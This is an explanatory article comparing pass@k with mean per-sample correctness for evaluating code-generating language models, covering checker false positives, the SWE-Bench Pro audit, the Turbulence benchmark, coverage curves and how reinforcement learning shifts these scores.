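Large k is also useful in reinforcement learning. In a typical setup for code, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that group.

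When a model trains on groups of 16 attempts at each problem, a problem's pass@16 is the chance that a group contains at least one success to learn from. A problem with a success rate of 0.005 per attempt produces a success in about 8% of groups, and a problem with a success rate of 0 never does. Their mean per-sample correctness differs by only 0.005.

Experiments support the idea that occasional success matters in reinforcement learning. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes tests of four training methods on a task that the starting model never solved. None of the methods received any reward, and all ended with a success rate of zero, including two that ran about five times longer than the others. In a setting where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all the methods learned the task.

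The number of groups that contain a success may matter more than whether any group does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a small artificial world in which a model had to learn to switch to a new action after its own failures. Whether it learned this in training depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with that action, which researchers can estimate before training starts. Near the critical number, the outcome of a single training run depended largely on chance.

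Results from language models trained on mathematics also support this. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares the pass@k of partly trained models with their accuracy after reinforcement learning, and finds that they generally rise together. The paper suggests pass@k as a low-compute way to predict whether such training will work. The correlation does not show that pass@k is the best predictor, since a stronger starting model is likely to do better on most measures. But the mechanism is still a reason to measure it, preferably with k close to the number of attempts that training will use.

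### How checker errors grow with k

All these uses depend on the checker's accuracy. Suppose a model cannot solve a problem, but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests as false positives. The problem adds 0.01 instead of 0 to the sum of per-problem mean scores. It adds 1 − 0.99^k to the sum of per-problem pass@k scores, which is 0.10 at k = 10 and 0.63 at k = 100. Drawing more samples to estimate pass@100 does not correct this error, because the estimate will converge to 0.63.

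When k is large, a checker that rejects correct programs distorts pass@k much less than one that accepts incorrect programs. If the model solves a problem half the time and the checker rejects half of the correct programs at random, the measured mean falls from 0.50 to 0.25, while pass@100 stays at practically 1.

False positives do not spread evenly over a benchmark. Consider an invented set of 100 problems. The model solves 50 of them with probability 0.5 and the other 50 never, and the tests accept 1% of wrong programs. A system draws samples until one passes and submits that program:

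| | 1 attempt | Up to 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted program | 25.8 | 81.7 |
| Problems where the submitted program is wrong | 0.8 | 32.2 |
| Share of submissions that are wrong | 3% | 39% |

The checker is equally accurate on every attempt. But the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so nearly all the problems that pass for the first time after that are ones it cannot solve, and the checker has accepted a wrong program. These false passes raise the measured pass@100 to 0.82, when the true value is 0.50. They barely change the mean, which is measured as 0.258 instead of 0.25.

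Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and the much larger HumanEval+ set to decide which programs were truly correct. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gently for the Code Llama models. They gave each correct program a benefit of 1 and each false positive a penalty. The best number of attempts is zero when the penalty is high enough. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even with computing treated as free.

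Iyengar gives an exact formula for the success of such a system on one problem. Let f be the chance that a wrong program passes and τ the chance that a correct one does. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system chooses at random among the accepted programs from N samples, it submits a correct one with probability

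(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor, the share of accepted programs that are correct, does not depend on N. The second, the chance that at least one program is accepted, approaches 1 as N grows. Their product therefore cannot exceed the first factor, however many programs are sampled. With p = 0.01, f = 0.01 and τ = 1, this limit is about 50%, although the true pass@k approaches 100%.

The ceiling also limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's test-passing programs are, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found several models in this position relative to GPT-4o.

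Iyengar finds that wrong programs from strong models pass fixed tests more often than those from weak models. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. But a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs, so its accepted programs can still be more reliable. If the weak model were correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. An evaluator still cannot measure a test suite's error rate with one model and assume it holds for another.

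The same arithmetic applies to training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the share of accepted answers that are wrong and shows that it rises as the model's ability falls. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong on problems that the model solves half the time, but 91% are wrong on problems that it solves once in a thousand attempts. Researchers who sample heavily to get at least one accepted answer for every hard problem will therefore collect many wrong answers.

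### The state of current tests: SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long, realistic changes to real repositories that OpenAI had earlier recommended to other developers. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public problems and flagged 286, which then went through two separate in-depth reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken problems (27.4% of the 731). In the other, experienced software engineers, five per problem, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

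The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 problems are broken, 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones.

Some of the flawed problems have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents flagged 4.1% of the benchmark for this flaw, and it was the most common verdict among the engineers for 9.4%. Extra attempts are most likely to produce a false success on these problems.

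The other flaws mostly make passing too hard. Some tests require details that the prompt never mentions, some prompts leave out requirements, and some suggest the wrong behaviour. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the problems are unsolvable and cites tests that require particular class names as an example. Extra attempts can help here by luck, since one of a hundred samples may happen to use the right name.

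Brown and colleagues had found the same difficulty in CodeContests, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. They also found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Removing those problems changed their results little, but making a hundred attempts at any one of them raises the chance that an incorrect program passes by luck.

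## Mean per-sample correctness and the case for reporting it

Mean per-sample correctness measures how often a single attempt works. This is the rate that matters to a person who asks a model for one program and uses whatever comes back, because they gain nothing from a correct program that a hundredth attempt might have produced.

### The definition and its other names

Mean per-sample correctness is the average of c/n over the problems, which is also the pass@1 estimate from the same n samples.

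*HPC-Coder-V2* (Chaturvedi, Nichols and colleagues, 2024), a paper on models that write parallel programs, gives the example of a prompt with ten samples, three of them correct. Pass@1 is 0.3, which the paper describes as a 30% chance of a correct first attempt. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, since three successes in ten are compatible with any success probability from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. The average over hundreds of problems is much more precise than the figure for any one of them.

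The metric has several other names. One is avg@n, where n is the number of samples per problem, as in avg@16. For agents, where each sample is a whole run, another name is the run-level pass rate. Honarvar, van der Wilk and Donaldson (2023), in *Turbulence*, call it the correctness score, or CorrSc, and Honarvar and Donaldson later renamed it the Accuracy Score.

The name "pass@1" can be ambiguous because researchers also use it for the score from a single greedy sample per problem. Suppose the greedy program for a problem is wrong, but 40% of the programs sampled at a higher temperature are right. Greedy sampling scores 0 and the average over many samples is about 0.4, and both may appear in a table as pass@1. A reader therefore needs to know n and the temperature. Many evaluators have used a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for larger k, so two columns of the same table may describe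 different sets of samples.

Evaluators should also use the same number of samples for every problem, or state which average they report. Suppose an agent completes ten runs of one problem, all correct, and two runs of another, both wrong. The average over problems is 50%, but 10 of the 12 runs, or 83%, are correct.

Each correct sample adds the same amount to the mean, whichever problem it solves. With 100 samples per problem, five more correct samples add 0.05 to a problem's score whether the number correct rises from 0 to 5 or from 90 to 95. The pass@100 estimate would rise from 0 to 1 in the first case and stay at 1 in the second. A developer can therefore raise the mean as much by making a model more reliable on easy problems as by getting occasional successes on hard ones.

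### A benchmark with a hundred versions of each problem

Turbulence is a benchmark of Python problems that Honarvar and colleagues wrote from scratch, so that models could not have learned the answers from the internet. It consists of 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. In one template, the task is to write a function that adds up the even integers between two positions in a list. The positions are 1 and 8 in one variant and 100 and 200 in another. Each template has 100 variants, for a total of 6,000 questions.

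The researchers call the variants of a template a neighbourhood. They are different problems with different answers, but a person who could solve one could almost certainly solve the rest. The researchers wanted to find cases where a model solves most of a neighbourhood but fails on particular values.

To count as correct, a program must be well formed, with the requested function name and number of arguments. It must also pass a fixed set of unit tests and give the same results as a reference solution on randomly generated inputs.

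The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command model and two small versions of Meta's CodeLlama, each at temperature 0 and at its default temperature. They sent every question five times, which produced 300,000 responses. Each template's CorrSc is the fraction of its 500 programs that are correct. GPT-4 did best, with 84.79% of its programs correct at temperature 0 and 82.15% at the default. Command did worst, with 5.57% and 6.27%.

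The smaller CodeLlama model performed unevenly within one neighbourhood of questions. At temperature 0, it wrote a correct function in all five runs when asked for the sum of the first 51 positive multiples of a number, but all five programs were wrong when the question asked for the first 56. One of the wrong programs added only the multiples between 1 and 56.

### Two successes in five

Honarvar and colleagues explain their choice of metric with an invented example. A model gets the same prompt five times, and two of its answers are correct. Pass@5 is 100%, because at least one answer is correct, but the overall correctness is 40%. They wanted to assess overall correctness, so they concluded that pass@k did not suit their study.

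The arithmetic is right, but the example is an objection only to pass@k with k above 1. Pass@1 from the same five answers is 40%, the number the researchers wanted. They write that they sent each prompt five times "(k=5)", which treats the number of samples, n, as if it determined the number of attempts in the metric, k. An evaluator with five samples can report pass@k for any k from 1 to 5.

The argument also needs a premise about how people will use the model. Variation in outputs is a reason to draw several samples, but it doesn't favor the mean over pass@k. If a model always gave the same program, the two metrics would agree for every k. Whether the mean of 40% or the pass@5 of 100% is more useful depends on how the five answers are used. A developer with a thorough test suite could run all five programs and keep one that works, so 100% would describe the result well. Someone who receives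 one of the five at random gets a working program 40% of the time.

Turbulence fits the second situation. Honarvar and colleagues point out that software such as code editors increasingly writes prompts and sends them to a model automatically, with no person checking them. If such a tool takes the first answer and has no tests, the mean is the right score, and the tool's developer can use it directly to estimate how many programs will be correct. GPT-4's mean is 84.79%, so a tool that sent it each of the 6,000 Turbulence questions once could expect about 5,090 correct programs.

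### An earlier warning about ChatGPT

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also rejected pass@k in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, partly on the grounds that developers were unlikely to keep asking a model until it produced a correct program. This is less true now that coding agents run tests and try again by themselves.

Their other objection was that pass@k gives only the share of tasks solved, which can conceal variation between requests. This is fair, but it applies to mean correctness too. A model that solves half of the problems on Monday and the other half on Tuesday averages 50% on both days.

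Ouyang and colleagues sent each of 829 problems to ChatGPT five times and compared what the five programs did on each test. For many problems, there was not one test on which all five programs gave the same output:

| Benchmark | Problems | No test with the same output from all five, temperature 1 | The same, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.76% | 43.64% |
| APPS (a sample) | 500 | 51.00% | 27.40% |
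| HumanEval | 164 | 47.56% | 18.29% |

These figures are for GPT-3.5 and come from a strict measure, since one broken program among five is enough to rule out agreement on every test. Compared in pairs instead, two programs for the same HumanEval problem agreed on 67% of the tests on average at temperature 1. Correctness also varied, which is a more direct sign of unreliable answers. For 39.63% of the HumanEval problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none, so a user who asked once could have received either.

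On CodeContests, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed the mean share of tests passed, from 15% to 16%, although the share of problems with no agreement rose by 32 percentage points. Ouyang and colleagues also searched 76 papers on code generation from 2022 and 2023 and found that only 21.1% considered this kind of variation. The models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They explain why researchers at the time thought they had to argue for repeated runs.

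### Three scores from the same five runs

A 2025 extension of Turbulence reports the mean alongside two further scores. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, tested 22 models at two temperatures, again with five runs of each question, and collected 1,320,000 responses. They calculated three scores for each template:

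- The Accuracy Score is the share of all 500 programs that are correct, which is CorrSc under a new name.
- The Correctness-Potential Score is the share of the 100 variants with at least one correct program among the five.
- The Consistent-Correctness Score is the share of variants for which all five programs are correct.

The researchers contrast these scores with pass@k, but the second score is pass@5 with n = 5, averaged over the variants of a template. The first paper had set this quantity aside as unsuitable. Using it in the extension makes sense, because the extension examines what a model can do at all as well as how often it succeeds.

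The Accuracy Score lies between the other two or equals them. A variant with two successes in five adds 0.4 to the total for the Accuracy Score, 1 to the total for the second score and 0 to the total for the third. A variant with no successes adds 0 to all three totals, and one with five adds 1 to all three. The gap between the second and third scores is therefore the share of variants on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

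The best models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, had similar mean correctness at temperature 0, between 82% and 85%. The mean across all models and both temperatures was 64.67%. No model solved every variant of every template in all five runs.

The ranking of the top models depended on which tests were used. On average, 6.92% of all responses passed the fixed tests but failed on random inputs. At temperature 0, this happened with 9.03% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses and 4.37% of GPT-4's. Haiku would have ranked first with 91.3% on the fixed tests alone, but adding the random inputs lowered its score to 82.3% and put it fourth among the models at that temperature, behind GPT-4 at 84.4%.

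### Equal averages from Dolphin and DBRX

Two of the weaker models had almost the same mean and very different results on the other scores. Dolphin 2.9.2 is a fine-tuned version of the open model Mixtral, and DBRX is an open model from the company Databricks. The extension sorts each model's 60 templates into four groups, and at temperature 0 they came out as follows:

| | Dolphin 2.9.2 | DBRX |
|---|---|---|
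| Programs that were correct | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Templates with no correct program | 0 | 12 |
| Templates with some variants solved and others never | 42 | 44 |
| Templates with every variant solved at least once, but some failures | 18 | 0 |
| Templates with all 500 programs correct | 0 | 4 |

Dolphin gave some correct answers on every template but wasn't reliable on any of them. DBRX gave no correct answers on a fifth of the templates and answered four others perfectly.

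Honarvar and colleagues compared models using Cliff's δ, a measure of effect size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen template score from one model is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither model tends to score higher. Ignoring the sign, the researchers call an effect negligible below 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474.

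Dolphin and DBRX were nearly equal on the mean (δ = −0.01). Dolphin was ahead on the added score for at least one success (δ = 0.42) and behind on the added score for five successes out of five (δ = −0.34). Dolphin even matched Llama-3.1-70B on the score for at least one success (δ = −0.02), although 71.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's programs were correct. It was far behind Llama-3.1-70B on the score for five out of five (δ = −0.63), where it was among the weakest models in the study.

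Some of this pattern may come from the service that ran the model. Dolphin's answers varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the default setting, and its three scores hardly changed. The service, which the researchers reached through an intermediary called OpenRouter, may not have applied the temperature setting. This is uncertain, because DBRX ran through the same intermediary and did respond to the setting. Either way, a reader could not have learned from the mean alone that the two models behaved so differently.

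### What temperature does to each score

The two temperature settings offer a cleaner comparison, because the model stays the same. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised the share of correct programs for 18 of the 22 models, but the average gain over all 22 was only about 1.6 percentage points. The number of templates with a perfect result changed far more:

| Model | Correct, temperature 0 | Correct, default | Perfect templates, temperature 0 | Perfect templates, default |
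|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 81.8% | 25 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.4% | 83.9% | 27 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.5% | 78.2% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 71.0% | 70.7% | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.1% | 60.8% | 20 | 2 |

Llama-3.1-70B's mean fell by a third of a percentage point, but it lost 20 of its 22 perfect templates. At temperature 0, a model mostly repeats itself, so it tends to get a variant right all five times or wrong all five times. At a higher temperature, it sometimes fails variants it would otherwise always solve and sometimes solves variants it would otherwise always fail. These changes largely cancel out in the mean. They push the other two scores in opposite directions, because occasional failures spoil perfect records and occasional successes turn complete failures into partial ones.

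The effect sizes show the same pattern across the whole study. The score for five successes out of five was higher at temperature 0 for all 22 models. The score for at least one success was higher at the default temperature for 21 of them and did not differ for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

| Score | Models with a significant change | Models with a significant change of at least medium size |
|---|---|---|
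| Share of programs correct | 5 | 0 |
| At least one success in five | 6 | 1 |
| Five successes in five | 14 | 7 |

Temperature also affected which models were in the top group, where differences were not significant and effect sizes were negligible. When configurations were ranked by mean correctness, seven of the eight in the top group were at temperature 0. All seven in the top group for five successes out of five were also at temperature 0, but six of the nine in the top group for at least one success were at their default temperature.

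The researchers recommend temperature 0 where consistent behaviour is critical and higher temperatures where varied solutions are useful. Their data support this advice, but five near-copies of one program are weaker evidence of reliability than five different programs.

### What the tests can and cannot settle

The significance tests are less informative than the effect sizes. Honarvar and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two models' sets of 60 template scores as unrelated, although both sets come from the same 60 templates. A test that compared the models template by template would detect smaller differences, so a "not significant" result is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

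Comparing many configurations also risks false positives. The 22 models at two temperatures make 44 configurations and 946 pairs. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 47 pairs would appear significantly different on each score even if all the configurations were equally good. Chance could therefore explain a single small difference in the study, but not the large ones.

Five runs are also too few to tell bad luck from a real gap in what a model can do. The extension labels a template "inconsistent generalisation" if the model solves some variants and fails all five runs on at least one other. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 variants on any run. The chance that it fails all five runs is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, for a given variant, and 64% for at least one of the 100. The template would probably get the label even though no variant is harder for the model than the rest.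 With an 80% chance of success on each run, the chance of at least one such failure falls to 3%.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. At its default temperature, Llama-3.1-405B solved a question about submatrices in all five runs when the number in the question was 107, and in none when it was 111. If the model had a 50% chance of solving any variant on each run, about three of the 100 variants would be solved in all five runs by luck, and about three would be solved in none. The researchers acknowledge that they would have preferred more runs and more variants but were limited by their budget. Running each of the two variants another 50 times would settle whether 111 is harder for the model.

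### Why pass@1 became the usual score

When Codex appeared in 2021, pass@k with k above 1 showed abilities that a single attempt often missed. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that papers have since moved to reporting only pass@1, because more powerful models produce correct code more often. They add that pass@1 is preferable for a user who wants the code to be right the first time.

The arithmetic of pass@k helps explain the change. Consider two models that solve every problem in a benchmark with the same probability:

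| Success probabilities | Difference in pass@1 | Difference in pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 10 points | 40 points |
| 0.80 and 0.90 | 10 points | less than 0.0001 points |

Pass@10 magnifies the difference between two weak models but nearly erases it between two strong ones, because both strong models are almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Real benchmarks also contain problems that are very hard for both models, and a large k can still separate the models on these. But pass@k adds less information as the number of such problems shrinks.

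Cost is another reason to report pass@1. Sampling each HumanEval problem 200 times produces 32,800 short functions, while doing the same for SWE-bench Verified takes 100,000 agent runs, which would cost $100,000 at a dollar per run. An evaluator who can afford only one run per problem has to report pass@1, although the result is noisier than an average over several runs.

The move to pass@1 has therefore brought the field closer to the score that Honarvar and colleagues argued for, but often without the repeated runs. One run of each Turbulence question would probably have shown that Dolphin and DBRX each get about half of their programs right, but it could not have shown that only one of them had templates it solved reliably.

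## Why the two metrics can rank models in opposite orders

A model that gets most of its correct samples from a few problems can rank above another model on mean per-sample correctness but below it on pass@k, because pass@k counts each solved problem only once.

### Two invented models

Suppose Model A solves every problem in a benchmark with probability 0.2. Model B solves four problems in ten with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. Model A's pass@k is then 1 − 0.8^k, and Model B's is 0.4 × (1 − 0.1^k):

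| k | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | B |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.396 | B |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 | A |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.40 | A |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.40 | A |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 | A |

With one attempt at each of 100 problems, Model A writes about 20 correct programs and Model B writes about 36. A second attempt at each problem adds about the same number again for each model. But about 32 of Model B's new correct programs are for problems it has already solved, so its count of solved problems rises by fewer than 4, while Model A's rises by about 16. After two attempts, Model B has solved nearly all of the 40 problems it can solve.

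Both rankings are correct. Model B is the better choice for someone who will use the first program generated, and Model A is the better choice for someone with reliable tests and time for three or more attempts.

### How the spread of successes affects pass@k

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k above 1, its slope, k(1 − p)^(k−1), falls from k at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.65 to the problem's pass@10, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than 0.001. Each change adds 0.1 to the problem's mean correctness.

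*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives two bounds that show how steeply pass@k rises at first. Pass@k is at most kp and at least 1 − e^(−kp). While kp is far below 1, k attempts are almost k times as likely to succeed as one attempt. Once k reaches 1/p, which is five attempts for Model A, the chance of success is at least 63%.

A curve that flattens in this way is concave, so for a given mean, pass@k is higher when successes are spread more evenly across problems. If Model B had p = 0.36 on every problem, its mean would still be 0.36, but its pass@2 would rise from 0.396 to 0.59 and its pass@10 from 0.40 to 0.99.

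For a given mean m, pass@k is highest when the model solves every problem with the same probability, which gives 1 − (1 − m)^k. It is lowest when the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. Extra attempts then add nothing, so pass@k equals m. A mean of 0.36 is therefore compatible with any pass@10 from 0.36 to 0.99, and Model B is near the bottom of that range. A model that solved every problem with probability 0.05 would have a slightly higher pass@10 than Model B, even though its mean would be less than one seventh of Model B's.

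Training can turn a model like A into a model like B. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) uses this to explain why reinforcement learning sometimes raises pass@k at small k and lowers it at large k. In this account, training raises the success probability towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, works out the extreme case, in which training moves every success probability to 1 or 0. Moving a problem from p to 1 raises its pass@k by (1 − p)^k, and moving it from p to 0 lowers its pass@k by 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p starts at 0.2, as it does for Model A, the changes are:

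| k | Gain when p rises to 1 | Loss when p falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

One gain makes up for four losses at k = 1, but at k = 10 it takes more than eight gains to make up for one loss. Zhou claims only that rare successes are at risk because they seldom occur during training, not that training must end this way.

### The coverage curve

*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cover@τ to show the full distribution of a model's success rates across problems. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, Cover@τ is the share of problems that the model solves with probability at least τ. At low thresholds this includes problems that the model solves only occasionally, while at high thresholds it includes only those the model solves reliably.

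Model A's coverage is 1 at thresholds up to 0.2 and 0 above that. Model B's is 0.4 at thresholds up to 0.9 and 0 above that. At a threshold of 0, every model has a coverage of 1, since no probability is below 0. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) therefore restricts the definition to thresholds above 0.

The area under the coverage curve equals mean correctness. With one problem, coverage is 1 up to that problem's p and 0 afterwards, so the area is a rectangle of height 1 and width p. With more problems, the curve is the average of these rectangles, and its area is the average p. Model A's area is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and Model B's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

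Pass@k is an average of the same curve with more weight on low thresholds. Dragoi and colleagues prove this in a few steps:

1. For one problem, pass@k starts at 0 when p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1). Adding up the slope from 0 to p therefore gives the problem's pass@k.
2. This equals the sum over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1), multiplied by 1 if τ is at most p and by 0 otherwise.
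3. Averaged over problems, these ones and zeros give the share of problems with p of at least τ, which is Cover@τ.

The result is

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

The weights integrate to 1, so this is a weighted average. At k = 1 every threshold has a weight of 1, and the formula gives the unweighted area.

Another way to understand the weights is to treat each attempt as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and succeeding if the number is no higher than p. At least one of k attempts succeeds exactly when the smallest of the k numbers is no higher than p. Pass@k is therefore the expected coverage at a threshold equal to the smallest of k random numbers. This smallest number averages 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for one attempt, about 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred.

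Under this formula, Model A's pass@k score is the total weight on thresholds up to 0.2, which is 20% at k = 1, 49% at k = 3 and 89% at k = 10, as in the first table. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is a similar average with weights kτ^(k−1), which are larger at high thresholds.

### When a reversal is possible

If one model's coverage is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k, because no weight is negative. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse as k changes only if their coverage curves cross.

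Model A's curve is 0.6 higher than Model B's up to τ = 0.2, and 0.4 lower from there to 0.9. Without weights, the areas of these two regions are 0.12 and 0.28, so Model B has the higher mean. With the weights for k = 10, the areas are 0.54 and 0.04, so Model A has a much higher pass@10. Dragoi and colleagues use the two unweighted areas to compare models whose curves cross.

If the two models' curves cross only once, their ranking can reverse at most once as k increases. Raising k by one multiplies the weight at each threshold τ by 1 − τ and by a factor that is the same for all thresholds, so thresholds below the crossing gain weight relative to those above it. Model A's curve is higher below the crossing, so once Model A overtakes Model B, it stays ahead at every larger k.

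Coverage curves can cross without the ranking reversing. If Model A solved every problem with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, its curve would still cross Model B's, but Model A would have the higher pass@k at every k, starting with 0.40 to 0.36 at k = 1. Dragoi and colleagues conclude from a similar example that pass@k can hide differences that the coverage curve reveals. This is true of any single k, and the differences are hard to see even on a plot of many. But the exact values of pass@k for every k together determine the distribution of p, so they contain all the information in the coverage curve.

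### What very large k measures

As k grows, nearly all the weight moves to thresholds close to 0. Pass@k then approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, however small, which is 1 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B.

Milletarì and Kundu show this effect in agents that carry out business tasks. They compared the open model Qwen-3.8-27b before and after reinforcement learning in five scenarios. Training raised the average success rate by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the scenario. At k = 5 the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost level. The researchers infer that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

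Schaeffer and colleagues found that how fast pass@k approaches its limit depends on the problems with the smallest nonzero p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adapts their proof to give the rate. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the gap between pass@k and its limit shrinks in proportion to k^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law. With b = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the gap. With b = 0.5, more problems have a tiny p, and halving the gap takes four times as many attempts.

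In theory, pass@k approaches 1 for almost any model as k grows, because a model that samples from its full vocabulary at a temperature above 0 gives every token, and therefore every program, some probability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The limit can be lower if the sampling software discards unlikely tokens, as it did in their experiments.

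Large k can also stop separating models at budgets that researchers do use. According to Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, existing base models solve nearly all the questions in the MATH-500 and AIME 2024 mathematics benchmarks when they get 1,024 attempts. (A base model here is the model before reinforcement learning.)

### The coverage curve on trained models

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and plotted the results as coverage curves. All the tests were in mathematics, with no programming problems. On OMEGA, a set of automatically generated problems, they tested the models on kinds of problem that differed from the training data. Some of the averages over five tasks were:

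| Model | Mean correctness | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GSPO (a variant of GRPO) | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| KL-Cov (limits the loss of variety during training) | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

GRPO and GSPO have almost the same mean, but GRPO covers more problems at the low threshold and GSPO covers more at the high one. KL-Cov covers more than both at each threshold shown. But on a separate integration task, KL-Cov had a lower mean than GRPO (58.6% to 59.7%) and scored higher at the high threshold (56.3% to 48.7%).

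On one OMEGA probability task, the untrained model had the highest pass@k at large k. Its coverage was also strong at thresholds below 0.01 but had dropped sharply by 0.025, so much of its advantage came from problems it solved less than once in 40 attempts.

Coverage is harder to estimate than pass@k. Cakiroglu and colleagues point out that with n samples, any threshold up to 1/n requires just one correct sample, so the estimate counts the same event as pass@n. With their 16 samples per problem, a threshold of 0.10 requires two correct samples and 0.20 requires four.

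The estimate of Cover@τ can be badly wrong when τ is close to a model's true success rate. Model A solves every problem with probability 0.2, so its true Cover@0.2 is 1. With 16 samples per problem, only about 40% of the problems would have the four successes required, so the estimate would be about 0.40. Testing more problems would not correct this. Pass@k has an unbiased estimator for any k up to n, the number of samples per problem. Cover@τ has none, because the average of any score based on n samples changes smoothly with the success probability p, while coverage jumps at the threshold.

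### Does large k reward guessing?

Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k partly measures luck. On the probability task, the test set has only 30 different answers, and the untrained model solved every problem in one version of it within 8,192 attempts. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would succeed with probability 1/30 on each attempt, so it would solve 29% of the problems with 10 attempts, 97% with 100 and practically all with 300. Its coverage would be 0 at any threshold above 0.034.

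The argument also applies to harder tests with short answers. Every answer in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts, so a high pass@1024 there is weak evidence of mathematical ability unless someone also checks the working.

Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the untrained model had solved, which it answered correctly less than 5% of the time. At least one correct answer had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 questions on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they suggest that most of the rare successes were not pure luck.

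A coverage threshold cannot distinguish a model that guesses correctly by luck from one that occasionally finds a valid solution without guessing, because it measures only reliability. Setting τ = 0.05 excludes the lucky guesser, but it also excludes a model that finds a valid solution once in 50 attempts.

Another remedy is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if its final answer is correct and a second model approves the reasoning. On this metric, the trained model they tested scored higher than its base model at every k up to 1,024.

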